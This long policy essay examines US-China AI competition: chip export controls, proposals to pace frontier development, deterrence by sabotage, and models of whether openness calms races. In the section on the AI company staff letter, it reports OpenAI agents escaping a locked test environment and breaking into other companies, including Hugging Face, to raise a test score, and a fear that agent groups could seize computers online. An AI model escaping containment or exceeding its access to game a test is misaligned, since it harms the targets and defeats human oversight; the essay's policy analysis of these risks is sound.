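Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that a rival who depends on them has more to lose from a break in relations and less reason to build its own. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has been the best-known of them. He said in December 2025 that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first, but he didn't think restrictions had slowed China. He added that China would not accept deliberately weakened chips, so America should offer it "the most competitive chips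 we can", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD have warned that tighter controls could speed up the development of a fully Chinese chip industry.

Huang has since become more guarded. He briefly resigned in November 2026, in a scandal involving a former executive of a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

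Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, makes this argument from experience in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep the technology from China's army. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered. Tiahrt thinks the same thing is happening with chips. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

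Those figures fit Huang's account, but they don't show how many chips Huawei would have sold without the controls. China's government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway and has rejected the dependence Huang offers. In September 2025 its internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. After Washington agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) objected that China didn't want it. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, reported that Chinese companies had held back from purchases on Beijing's guidance. American conditions on how they could use the chips also hindered purchases.

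Copeland argues that trade dependence makes peace more likely when states expect the trade to continue. Washington has restricted chip sales since 2022 and changed the rules many times, so Beijing would be unwise to assume that supplies will last. One more offer to sell gives Beijing little more reason to expect that they will.

Chinese companies take a different view from their government, because they need good chips this year. Before the latest rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Chinese developers therefore depend on American technology, but they get much of it through other countries.

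### The case for denial

Supporters of denying China advanced chips think computing power is America's main advantage and see no reason to sell it. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, called keeping the best AI chips from Beijing "essential to our national security" in 2025. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang at the December hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hadn't met a single American who wanted China's army to use American AI against them. Scott's and Warren's statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

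Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, answers the claim that denial merely creates a Chinese competitor. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argued in October 2025 that total computing power is what matters, meaning the number of chips multiplied by their quality. Huawei's best chip at the time roughly matched Nvidia's H100 on paper and probably did worse in use. McGuire thought Huawei was stuck with an older manufacturing process, so it would struggle to improve its chips while Nvidia's kept getting better. That means Huawei's shipments can nearly double and China can still fall further behind. His argument is a good reply to Tiahrt's comparison, because European companies already knew how to build satellites, while China can't easily replace the foreign machines that make advanced chips.

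Commercial peace theory predicts that denying China AI chips weakens one of its reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. Such a war would probably stop production at the factories that make America's AI chips. China would share that loss if it bought the chips, but if it already can't get them, most of the loss falls on America and its allies.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The evidence on whether denial works is about to improve. Since 2023, American rules had banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but companies thought they could still rent time on chips in those countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to end this. Its terms, which The National Law Review's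 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out, work as follows:

- An overseas data centre needs an American licence to use advanced chips to supply a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and linked data centres count together.
- The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner needs permission.
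- Sellers need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and officials will decide case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Chinese companies can also still rent computing power inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). This exception to a policy of denial makes sense in Farrell and Newman's terms, because Washington can monitor a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia, and can cut off a customer at short notice.

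The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law that would.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the rule to hurt it. It rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas suppliers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more, and that computing capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The same person thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around the middle of 2027. The Business Times, which carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model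 development* (2026), adds that Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

This is one anonymous estimate of the worst case, and Moonshot is unusually exposed because other Chinese developers use more domestic hardware. Its delays are also partly due to American companies getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that restrictions don't slow China.

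Whether the United States should sell chips to China or deny them depends heavily on when AI becomes decisive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable later as it switches to domestic chips. If AI becomes decisive within two or three years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will arrive too late to matter. If it takes 15 years, denial will have turned a customer into a competitor and delayed China only briefly.

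### What Congress is considering

Congress is close to making denial harder to reverse. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three measures on chips, and on 3 December Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to keep them in the final text. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access.
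- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a way of tracking their location or of monitoring stocks.
- The Match Act would further limit sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after talks with their governments.

Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and President Trump has to sign it. The administration helped draft parts of these measures but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

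David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that he endorsed a post complaining that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA". A president who can't relax chip controls can't offer to do so in a negotiation. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

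### Using the threat to get a slowdown

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want to use the controls as leverage, but their goal is to get both countries to slow down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), written in October, they argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. America should therefore be ready to threaten to restrict China's access to what it needs.

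The model by Roussel and colleagues helps to show why the threat has to be conditional. In one case, the leader pauses but the follower races, because racing is worth 21 points to the follower and pausing only 12. If America, as the leader, promised to cut off China's chips only if China raced, and the cutoff would reduce China's chance of winning from 38% to below about 22%, China would do better to pause.

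In this model, keeping China in second place by denying it chips whether it races or pauses makes it less willing to agree to a slowdown, much as Salib and Goldstein say. The policy widens the gap in both cases, and a follower far behind has little to lose by racing. The harm from a catastrophe at which the follower prefers to match a pause rises from about 1.6 when the countries are level to 3.9 when the gap is 0.3.

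Their plan depends on China believing that America will cut off chips if it races and supply them if it doesn't. The AI Overwatch Act would make the promise to supply chips less believable by limiting the president's freedom to act for at least 18 months. The plan also depends on Washington wanting a slowdown, and so far Washington has used its leverage for other things. Bloomberg's reporting in The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which America held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying minerals. America has already traded that restraint for minerals, so it can't offer it again in return for slower AI development.

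Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* is harsher about the administration's habit of selling access to chips for a share of the proceeds. It argues that officials are auctioning access without debating whether denying China the chips works. Each deal also gives Beijing some reason to think that the next restriction is for sale too, and that it can get relief without slowing its AI programme.

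### What the chip trade does now

In late 2026 the trade in AI chips is more a means of coercion between the United States and China than a source of mutual dependence. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there, though it earned $2.4 billion in the region from weaker chips in the three months to October. So little trade remains that neither side has much reason to protect it for its own sake. America would also lose little by cutting it further, so by Gartzke's reasoning doing so would be a poor signal of resolve.

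The wider economic relationship still seems to restrain both governments. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that when the data centre rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders. But a week later, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Mutual dependence may well have prevented another round of the trade war, but it didn't stop Washington from tightening the controls or persuade either country to slow its AI development.

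The threat still has some bargaining value, because officials can grant or refuse licences for overseas data centres one at a time, and the main deadline falls five weeks after the trade truce expires on 10 January. But it weakens as China builds its own chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that Beijing's priority is to wean the country off American technology within two to three years. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, America will have much less to threaten China with or offer it.

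## The case that governments have to set the pace

Trade has not led Washington or Beijing to slow AI development, and companies that care only about profit will race whenever the danger looks small enough. Some people, many of whom work for the companies that would have to slow down, conclude that governments have to set the pace.

### The letter from the AI companies' staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They didn't ask anyone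 to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so a company can stop alone if an incident alarms it enough.

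A regulator would need a measurable definition of pacing to enforce it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the timing of AI development above a specified capability level within a jurisdiction, which could cover one country or many.

Companies might try to agree on a pace without the government, but American antitrust law may forbid it, because competitors who jointly hold back a product look a lot like competitors who restrict supply to raise prices. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might block even the verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws nevertheless called on the companies in a September letter to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

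Even a lawful agreement would bind only the companies that joined it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which Amodei says he prefers regulation of every leading American developer because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei used to see little point in slowing down because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had changed his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar group could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or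 two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

His September plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
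3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets them out in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a leading model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
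- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or a licensed outsider would test models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily.
- **A waiting period.** A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
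- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's safety and security did not match what it could do.

These powers go further than what Amodei wanted only months before. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June he called for outside tests and government power to keep dangerous models off the market. The November principles also cover models that a company trains and keeps for itself, which neither customers nor foreign governments can see.

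### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some arithmetic shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose the next model would take T months to build with existing AI, and a new model would make the work k times as fast. If the developer has to wait w months before it can use the new model, it carries on with the old one in the meantime. The job then takes w + (T − w)/k months instead of T/k, so the rule adds

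w(1 − 1/k)

months, as long as the wait is shorter than T. With a wait of three months, the delay is about 0.6 months if the new model speeds up the work by a quarter, 1.5 months if it doubles the speed and 2.7 months if it makes the work ten times as fast. The rule therefore costs little while people do most of the research, and has nearly its full effect once AI does.

The rule applies only to a model that is much stronger than the last, so a developer could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. The agency could prevent this by measuring progress over several models together.

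Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. By the same formula, this delays the next model by a week if the newly trained model doubles the speed of research. Anthropic also postponed its next large training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News reports that the company has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

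These voluntary measures are partly meant to spread by example. Amodei still believes in what he calls a "race to the top", in which market-like pressures lead competitors to copy good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But he admits that a company has most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic thus draws its competitors into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if the safety standard at the top is too low.

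### Who would gain from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules that bind them and use them against competitors. David Sacks made this charge in the September post that told the AI companies to slow down by themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow it without an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police their competitors. If they refused to slow down without the regulations they preferred, he would conclude that they were seeking regulatory capture.

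Later events have weakened the claim about a duopoly. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last one leads an independent index of coding agents. Anthropic's decision to postpone its training run did not stop Google. If a third company can set the pace, two companies that slow down will mostly lose customers to it.

President Trump made the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Strict rules could bankrupt Anthropic or protect it from competition, but the same rules are unlikely to do both.

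Other critics worry about the effect on future companies. The American Conservative argues that only large companies could afford to comply, and that free models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. It also points to financial and family ties between Anthropic and people who have funded METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, asks who would restrain officials once they had the power to shut a model down.

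The details of the bills answer some of this. The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its heaviest routine duty, continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, falls only on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, thresholds far beyond a start-up's reach. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, accepts this but expects a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations qualify and each takes months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits, even though no rule forbids its model. The bill would require Congress's auditors to check for such a shortage every year.

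Anthropic's lobbying gave the critics better evidence. In September, a draft bill it had shown to congressional offices leaked. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws, and thezvi argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard offered in exchange was too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise that part. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they had followed the rules. That answers Sacks's complaint that companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

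The charge of capture is weakest against the waiting period. The company with the strongest model gives up the most by waiting to use it, while a company with an older model can keep working, so an incumbent that wanted only to hold its position would be unlikely to choose this rule. The charge is more serious against the evaluators, because a company that helps choose its own inspectors can influence what they find.

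Even if Amodei's motives were purely commercial, the danger could be real. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and so doesn't want the industry to police itself. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks Amodei asks for too little. He responded to the November essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

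### Why democracies first

Amodei puts coordination among democracies before coordination with China for two reasons. Companies under American law can let evaluators in and answer to courts, whereas outsiders would find it much harder to verify what a Chinese company had done. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues more broadly that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules that govern it, and that democracies already have a large advantage in computing power.

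That advantage limits how much they can slow down. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company matched Anthropic's six-week delay, it would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. If each new model had a waiting period of 1.5 months, four models would use up six months, the whole lead at the low end of his range. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants measures to stop rivals from training on American models' answers, in addition to the chip controls and better security meant to widen the lead.

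In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't give a country military dominance unless it also has factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, America could hardly assume it would still control the AI. The size of the prize matters here as much as it did in the RAND model. If a few months' lead decides little, America can slow down by more than Amodei allows.

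### The Chinese reply

China's state-run newspaper Global Times called the September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper has obvious reasons to object, but its objection follows from the game between a leader and a follower. If both pause, the leader keeps its lead and will probably still win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower that is far behind can therefore do better by racing while the leader pauses than by pausing too.

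Amodei's plan gives China little to make up the difference. He wants America to seek coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would face the controls whether or not it slowed down. Under the conditional threat that Salib and Goldstein propose, China would at least get chips in return for restraint. Amodei could answer that China, if it had plenty of chips, would use the slowdown to overtake America. That is a good reason to keep the controls until inspectors can see what China does with its computing power, but it gives us little reason to expect China to slow down before then.

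Chinese and American worries about AI also differ, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the September summit, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and stop guarding against each other. He also wanted looser controls on advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Trump's stated worry is losing. The two governments could agree to keep AI away from terrorists without addressing what divides them, whether China should be allowed to catch up.

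### How a leader could reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the leader in AI could reassure its rivals. A government that wants to win would call itself responsible, just as one that wants mutual restraint would. Rivals can therefore learn about the leader's intentions only from steps that a government trying to win would be unlikely to take.

Suppose Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington wants restraint or wants to win, and Washington then publishes evaluators' reports on its companies. If a government seeking restraint would always publish, but one that wanted to win would also publish half the time for the good publicity, Beijing's estimate that Washington wants restraint rises from 50% to 67%. If publishing would hurt a government's chances of winning, so that one that wanted to win would publish only a tenth of the time, the estimate rises to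 91%. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched rivals had to be 79% sure of each other when C, the cost of catastrophe, was 2, so publishing would reassure them enough only in the second case.

A law is a more credible signal than a company's promise. Anthropic could drop its 14-day rule tomorrow, but Congress would have to repeal a statutory waiting period in public, and foreign governments would have time to notice. A law also partly addresses Jervis's worry that today's leaders can't bind their successors. But if the law covered only companies, Beijing would still be uncertain about any model the Pentagon built for itself.

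Evaluators also have to be trusted. METR can tell Americans whether Anthropic has kept its commitments, but Sacks, a White House adviser, already dismisses its independence, and a Chinese official has even less reason to rely on it. Reassuring Beijing would probably require inspectors it had helped to choose, or measurements it could check itself, such as a data centre's power use. Either would also reveal information that companies and armies would rather hide from a rival.

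### Deterrence by sabotage

A harsher approach needs much less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers could deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

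The argument starts from the premise, which Katzke and Futerman also borrowed, that a state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. If that failed, they could attack power supplies or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing alone, so the threat provides the penalty that mutual restraint needs in a prisoner's dilemma.

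To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to make clear what they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also suggested building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to reduce false alarms.

The main objection is that a rival may not see the bid in time, since a breakthrough in algorithms might need no new buildings that a satellite could photograph. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the state that attempts it, a sabotaged attempt is worth −50, and not trying is worth zero. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. If the rival has a 90% chance of detecting the project and its sabotage then works 80% of the time, the overall chance is 72% and the threat deters the attempt. If the chance of detection is only 60%,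 the overall chance falls to 48% and the attempt is worth 28 on average.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies and sabotaging their projects is relatively easy, and that large data centres are hard to hide or defend. This was a strong reply in 2025, but Amodei's plan would weaken it. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to protect its model better against theft. Measures against theft also keep out the spies and saboteurs on whom this kind of deterrence relies. A government that wanted both security and deterrence would have to let its rival see some of what it was doing, for example through inspections.

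The threat of attack has other weaknesses besides detection. Destroying a data centre delays a project, but copies of the model and the knowledge of how to train it survive, so a rival may have to attack repeatedly. The rival also has to tell when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance. Attacking too early may start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, and fear of that war could make the rival wait too long.

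Even if the threat works, it doesn't limit the pace of development. Two states could approach superintelligence together as fast as they liked, as long as neither got far enough ahead to alarm the other.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments began to talk about these dangers in 2026, but they haven't agreed to slow down.

| Date | Step | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
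| 24 September | Trump and Xi set up a dialogue and agree to create a channel for reporting AI incidents | None |
| 29 September | Trump and six American companies sign a voluntary accord on safety controls | None directly |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss keeping people in charge of military decisions | None; it concerns how armies use AI |
| 30 November | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact | None yet |

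The September summit produced the most concrete step. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. Trump had said that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, but China's account of the talks does not mention any such agreement.

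In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). But he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out a week before the leaders met again in Shenzhen.

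After that meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from China's state news agency, which mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but didn't say what they were. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety at the same meeting. Washington had announced its rule on overseas data centres three days earlier.

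The American accord covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the text leaves open the option of making these steps law later. An auditor might find a problem that delays a model, but a company whose controls work can go as fast as it likes. At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

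Britain has gone further in its statements. On 30 November its Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these proposals limits how fast AI is developed, though independent checks would help to enforce such a limit.

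Agreements to talk still have some value. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking another's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, which would lower the risk of war even if both kept racing. Whether talks lead to limits depends on what the governments want. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban crisis, and signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

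### The cost of waiting

Governments may not have nine years in the case of AI. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) discusses why restraint may become harder the longer they wait. One reason is the speed of AI research. If automation doubles that speed, AI will advance as much during a year of treaty negotiations as it would once have in two. The United States may also lose its leverage over chips before a deal is made, and more developers will have to agree as more become able to build dangerous systems.

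Waiting has had benefits too. According to Amodei, a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early to teach anyone much. Governments that act too soon also risk writing rules for the wrong technology, and voters may not accept a second set if the first fails.

The employees who signed the July letter avoid much of this problem, because they asked governments to build the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Suppose reliable inspections take two years to develop, and in three years AI will be too dangerous to leave unchecked. A government that starts now would finish with a year to spare, while one that waits 18 months would finish six months late. The planned exchange on how to test models before release is the closest that Washington and Beijing have come to starting this work.

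## Whether sharing knowledge calms a race or speeds it up

People who hope that openness will calm AI competition usually want rivals to do more than compare how they test their models. They may want rivals to share information about their progress, methods that make AI safer, or discoveries that make it more capable. A company or government can share any one of these without the others, and each affects a race differently.

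### Seeing how far a rival has got

Rivals who can see each other's progress should be less likely to panic over an imaginary lead. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this knowledge can also make a race more dangerous. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
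- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The quantity e is enmity. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

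Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6, enmity is 0.5 and both teams know all this. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2, so winning is worth almost s − 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.5s. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above 0.4. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, just enough to stop the follower from trying, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety is

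s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability.

If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e. The leader now chooses 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.53, and the risk is 47%. So learning that its rival was close made the leader less careful. But if the follower's capability were only 0.2, the gap of 0.6 would let the leader win with complete safety, and sharing capability levels would cut the risk from 47% to zero.

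Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Openness is more dangerous than secrecy in the top row and safer in the bottom row. Teams that don't know their own capabilities or anyone else's are the most careful, because they can't tell when skimping on safety would win the race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that position, since the researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies in 2026 know much more about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter most now.

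The model assumes that the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny lead extremely valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added some luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. (It is the inverse of σ in Roussel and colleagues' model.) A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5, and an 88% chance when m is 20.

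In one example, Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9 and let capabilities range up to 1.44. Openness is safer than secrecy only when m is below 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below 6, luck matters more, so a state gains little by cutting safety to beat a close rival, and openness does less harm. Openness still does some good, because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

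Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that secrecy had led a country that thought it was behind to take more risks. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead. Accurate information about Soviet missiles came too late to stop the build-up, or perhaps couldn't have stopped it.

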